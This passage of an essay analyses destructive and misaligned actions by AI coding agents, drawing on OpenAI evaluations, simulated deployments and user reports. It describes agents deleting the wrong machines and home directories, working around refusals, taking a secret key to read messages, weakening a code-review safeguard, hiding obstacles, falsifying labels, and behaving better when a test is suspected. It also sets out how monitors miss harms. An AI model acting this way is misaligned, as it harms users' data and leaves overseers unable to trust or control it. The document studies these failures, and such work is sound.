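| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The largest improvement came with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model trained with the simulated user. If the score is the share of tasks in which the user's work survived, failures fell by half, from 24% to 12%. They then rose to 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released in July 2026. Part of that increase may be due to the removal of extra prompts that urged caution. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with these prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that the model could work more independently.

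These failure rates come from a test that OpenAI made difficult on purpose, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures. The score also doesn't reflect how much the user lost, since overwriting a comment and overwriting a week's work both count as failures. As OpenAI describes the training, the reward depended only on whether the agent reverted the user's edits, so the penalty didn't grow with the damage. It also didn't specifically cover deletions outside the project, such as the one that erased the Claude Code user's home directory.

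### Replaying real work with a new model

OpenAI also searches for misbehaviour by the coding agents its employees use, and rates what it finds from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system, or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

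This scale is closer to a cost function than the avoidance score is, but it still doesn't measure losses. Deleting a nearly empty cloud folder without approval and deleting a company's only backup could both be rated severity 3, and a minor step in a misaligned plan would rank above them.

To predict how a new model will behave, OpenAI simulates its deployment. It takes recorded conversations between employees and coding agents, cuts each one off before the agent's final turn, and has the new model continue from there. Another model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of the real tools' responses, so the new model never touches the real systems. A monitoring model then reads the agent's reasoning and assigns a severity. To check how realistic the simulation is, OpenAI has a judge model pick the real conversation from a pair. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked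 the simulated one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the simulation for GPT-5.5, both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the new model. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It attributes such behaviour mostly to the agent's eagerness to complete the task and its tendency to read instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid. It suspects that the increase came partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and it saw stronger effects when the instructions stressed persistence.

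In one case from employees' use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked. Instead of taking a minute to ask which machines the user meant, it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

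A simulation like this can find only what its monitor recognises. In tests reported with GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated severity 3. The monitor gave the right rating or a higher one 97.6% of the time, compared with 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. To test how it would handle a kind of harm that nobody had listed, the researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions. It still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Cases rated 2 may go unread, because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4.

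### Deleted home directories

A week after GPT-5.6's release, users were reporting losses similar to the one in December. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database, the live data behind a running service. Vaughan (2026) adds in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Shumer's agent was doing a clean-up task, and that Lemos's agent had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked.

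OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports of these deletions. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, they most commonly happened when the user had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off two protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). One is the sandbox, which by default limits the agent's edits to the current project. The other is auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can reject them. The agent tried to redefine `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder, then made what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory.

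`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named setting whose current value the computer substitutes when it runs a command. It normally refers to the user's home folder, where programs often store their settings. An agent can reasonably point it at a temporary folder to run a test without touching the user's own settings, then delete that folder afterwards. But a change to an environment variable can apply to one command and not to the next. If the change has lapsed when the agent deletes `$HOME`, the computer substitutes the original value, and the command deletes the user's home folder instead. Sottiaux's short account doesn't say whether it happened this way, but it is an easy mistake to make.

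In the Claude Code case, the text of the command showed that it would be destructive. A command that uses `$HOME`, however, can have the same text whether it deletes an empty folder or every file the user owns. A weight on dangerous tokens in the training loss couldn't separate these two cases, because they differ in the state of the computer.

OpenAI confirmed that its model had deleted home directories, and explained why. The explanation doesn't cover the lost database, the evidence for which is Lemos's account. Sottiaux acknowledged that the cause doesn't excuse the behaviour. In a longer quotation on Slashdot, he says the system shouldn't act this way even in full-access mode, and promises new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer settings and additional safeguards.

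Vaughan found no reported deletion in which the sandbox or approval requests were on. This is expected, because a sandboxed agent that made the same mistake with `$HOME` should only have received an error message. The permissions determined whether the mistake did damage, but they didn't cause it. A recent backup would also have reduced the damage, as would a file system like YoloFS that holds deletions back until the user approves them.

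Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how rare the deletions were, because the number of full-access sessions isn't public. If there were, say, five deletions in ten million sessions, a simulated deployment of 54,000 tasks would have less than a 3% chance of containing even one. Sound pre-release tests could therefore still miss an error of this kind.

In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that Codex now checks the target of every deletion command before running it. The website 0dev lists two other changes: an instruction not to reuse the system's environment variables, and more reinforcement learning on safety. The target check is probably the most dependable of the three, because it doesn't depend on the agent identifying the folder correctly.

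Users have continued to report damage. In the GitHub post *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports a loss of more than $10,000 after asking the newer GPT-6 Sol to restart a server. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages a Linux computer's services.) The account is unconfirmed, and a single report can't show whether such errors have become more or less common.

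### Fewer flags with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did better in simulation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. Neither model reached severity 4.

The 53% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. But Sol's 0.135% isn't comparable with the 0.01% reported for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had meanwhile widened its list of misbehaviour from six categories to eleven and changed other parts of the procedure.

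Each task in the simulation covers only one turn of the agent's work. If turns were independent, a 20-turn session with Astra would receive a severity-3 flag about 1.2% of the time. A million single turns would produce about 630 such flags. Both figures assume that other people's work resembles that of OpenAI's employees, an assumption the company cautions against.

The flags also aren't a count of deletions. OpenAI published four examples of Astra's severity-3 behaviour, and all of them involve access or permissions:

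- It took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.
- It changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.
- It added test users directly to a database after the normal route had refused.
- It gave an automated helper broader permissions than the job needed.

In the summaries, none of these destroyed anything, though the last two could make a later mistake more damaging. Flags for credential searches became more frequent with Astra, even though total flags fell.

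A separate test measures destructive actions directly. It places the model in simulated workplace software, such as email, sales and project-management tools, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the agent should stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

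| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Instructions on when to ask reduced Sol's measured rate of destructive actions to 0.0% and cut its unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. Astra avoided destructive actions even without the instructions, so further training can apparently have the same effect. But a measured rate of 0.0% can't rule out rare errors. Even 1,000 runs without a destructive action would, by the 3/n rule, be compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, thousands of times higher than a user with an irreplaceable database could accept.

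Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the filter catches only suspicion that a model writes down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41–51% of Astra's runs in its own tests, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

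GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the name "blocker deception". It can contribute to destructive errors because a user who doesn't hear about an obstacle can't correct what the agent does next. In the virtual-machine case, the agent turned to the wrong machines after it failed to find the right ones.

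### Habit, reward or mistake

None of these incidents proves that likelihood training was at fault. Every agent had been through post-training, and in the July cases someone had also given the agent broad permissions. At least three causes could lead an agent to run the same destructive command.

The agent may be repeating a habit from its training text. Scripts often end by deleting their temporary files, and the people who wrote them usually knew that the files were temporary. An agent that copies this ending without that knowledge will be right nearly every time. The stray `~/` in the Claude Code command fits this pattern less well, because few people would type it there. It looks more like a token with a small leftover probability that happened to be sampled. Anthropic could, in principle, check this by computing the probability that the model gave to `~/` at that point. A value of 0.001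 would suggest an unlucky draw, while 0.9 would mean that something in the session had made the deletion seem correct, and taking the most probable token wouldn't have prevented it.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards agents for completing tasks but doesn't penalize them for going too far, which teaches them to get around obstacles. The virtual machine case fits this explanation because the agent replaced the missing targets instead of reporting that it couldn't proceed. The explanation also fits an OpenAI test in which agents doing a workplace task ran into a barrier, such as a refusal of access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test ran without the usual safeguards.

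Or the agent may have been wrong about the facts. An agent that deletes `$HOME` because it mistakes it for a temporary folder would have done the right thing if its belief had been true, so it isn't ignoring a risk or overstepping its instructions. OpenAI's monitor might not flag such a case, because it judges misalignment by the agent's reasoning, which here would describe an ordinary clean-up.

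Ambiguous instructions can make any of these worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Adding one restriction that excluded the internet more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour.

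The explanations make different predictions, so a developer could tell them apart by replaying the same risky moments many times and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the cause is habit | If it is the reward for finishing | If it is a mistake of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as it was before reinforcement learning | Errors remain | Errors become rarer | Depends on which model reads the situation better |
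| Remove the obstacle to the task | Little change | Errors become rarer | Little change |
| Show the agent exactly what the command will delete | Some errors remain | Errors remain | Errors disappear |

The comparison in the top row matters most for the pretraining objective, but OpenAI doesn't report it for destructive actions in its system cards. The improvement from Sol to Astra can't replace it because several possible causes changed at once. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The proposed comparison would also be imperfect, because a model without reinforcement learning may be too weak an agent to get into the same situations. Replaying recorded sessions from just before the error would help.

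Reading the agent's reasoning is an easier way to tell a mistake from a deliberate workaround, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier to detect. Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information than before.

If rewards turn out to be the main cause, log loss would not be directly responsible, but the original problem would remain, because a reward for finishing also leaves out how much harm an error does.

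### Telling an agent what is at stake

An agent that accounts for the harm its errors could cause should become more careful as the stakes rise, without a separate rule for every case. OpenAI's tests of whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer provide weak evidence of this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages, but 0.93 for general confirmations. Other recent models show the same pattern. The evidence is weak because the confirmation policy names the high-risk actions, and a payment may be easier to recognise than other actions that require confirmation.

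Apollo Research came closer to testing the effect of stakes alone. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo also ran versions of the task in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would later harm welfare. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 of these runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at its baseline rate. By the 3/n rule, its rate with the explanation was probably below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without it.

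This is good evidence that stating a harm can change what an agent does, even when the behaviour is already rare. However, the evidence concerns false labels, not deletions, and a prompt that dwells on harm may also lead a model to infer that it is being tested. In real work, users seldom explain what harm a mistake would do. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a disk probably won't mention that it holds the only copy of a thesis.

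Another approach is to let the agent quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with risky tools and told them they could quit if they weren't confident of proceeding safely. With explicit instructions on when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for the proprietary models. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The drawback of quitting rather than asking the user is that the user gets no result, but quitting works even when no one is available to answer.

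Quitting, asking for confirmation and weighing the stakes all depend on the agent noticing that something might be wrong. They would probably have helped with the virtual machines, where the missing names were a clear warning, but much less with an agent that was sure `$HOME` was a temporary folder. A decision threshold has the same weakness, since that agent would report a chance of disaster close to zero and proceed. Preventing such errors requires a check of the folder that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, made before the command runs.
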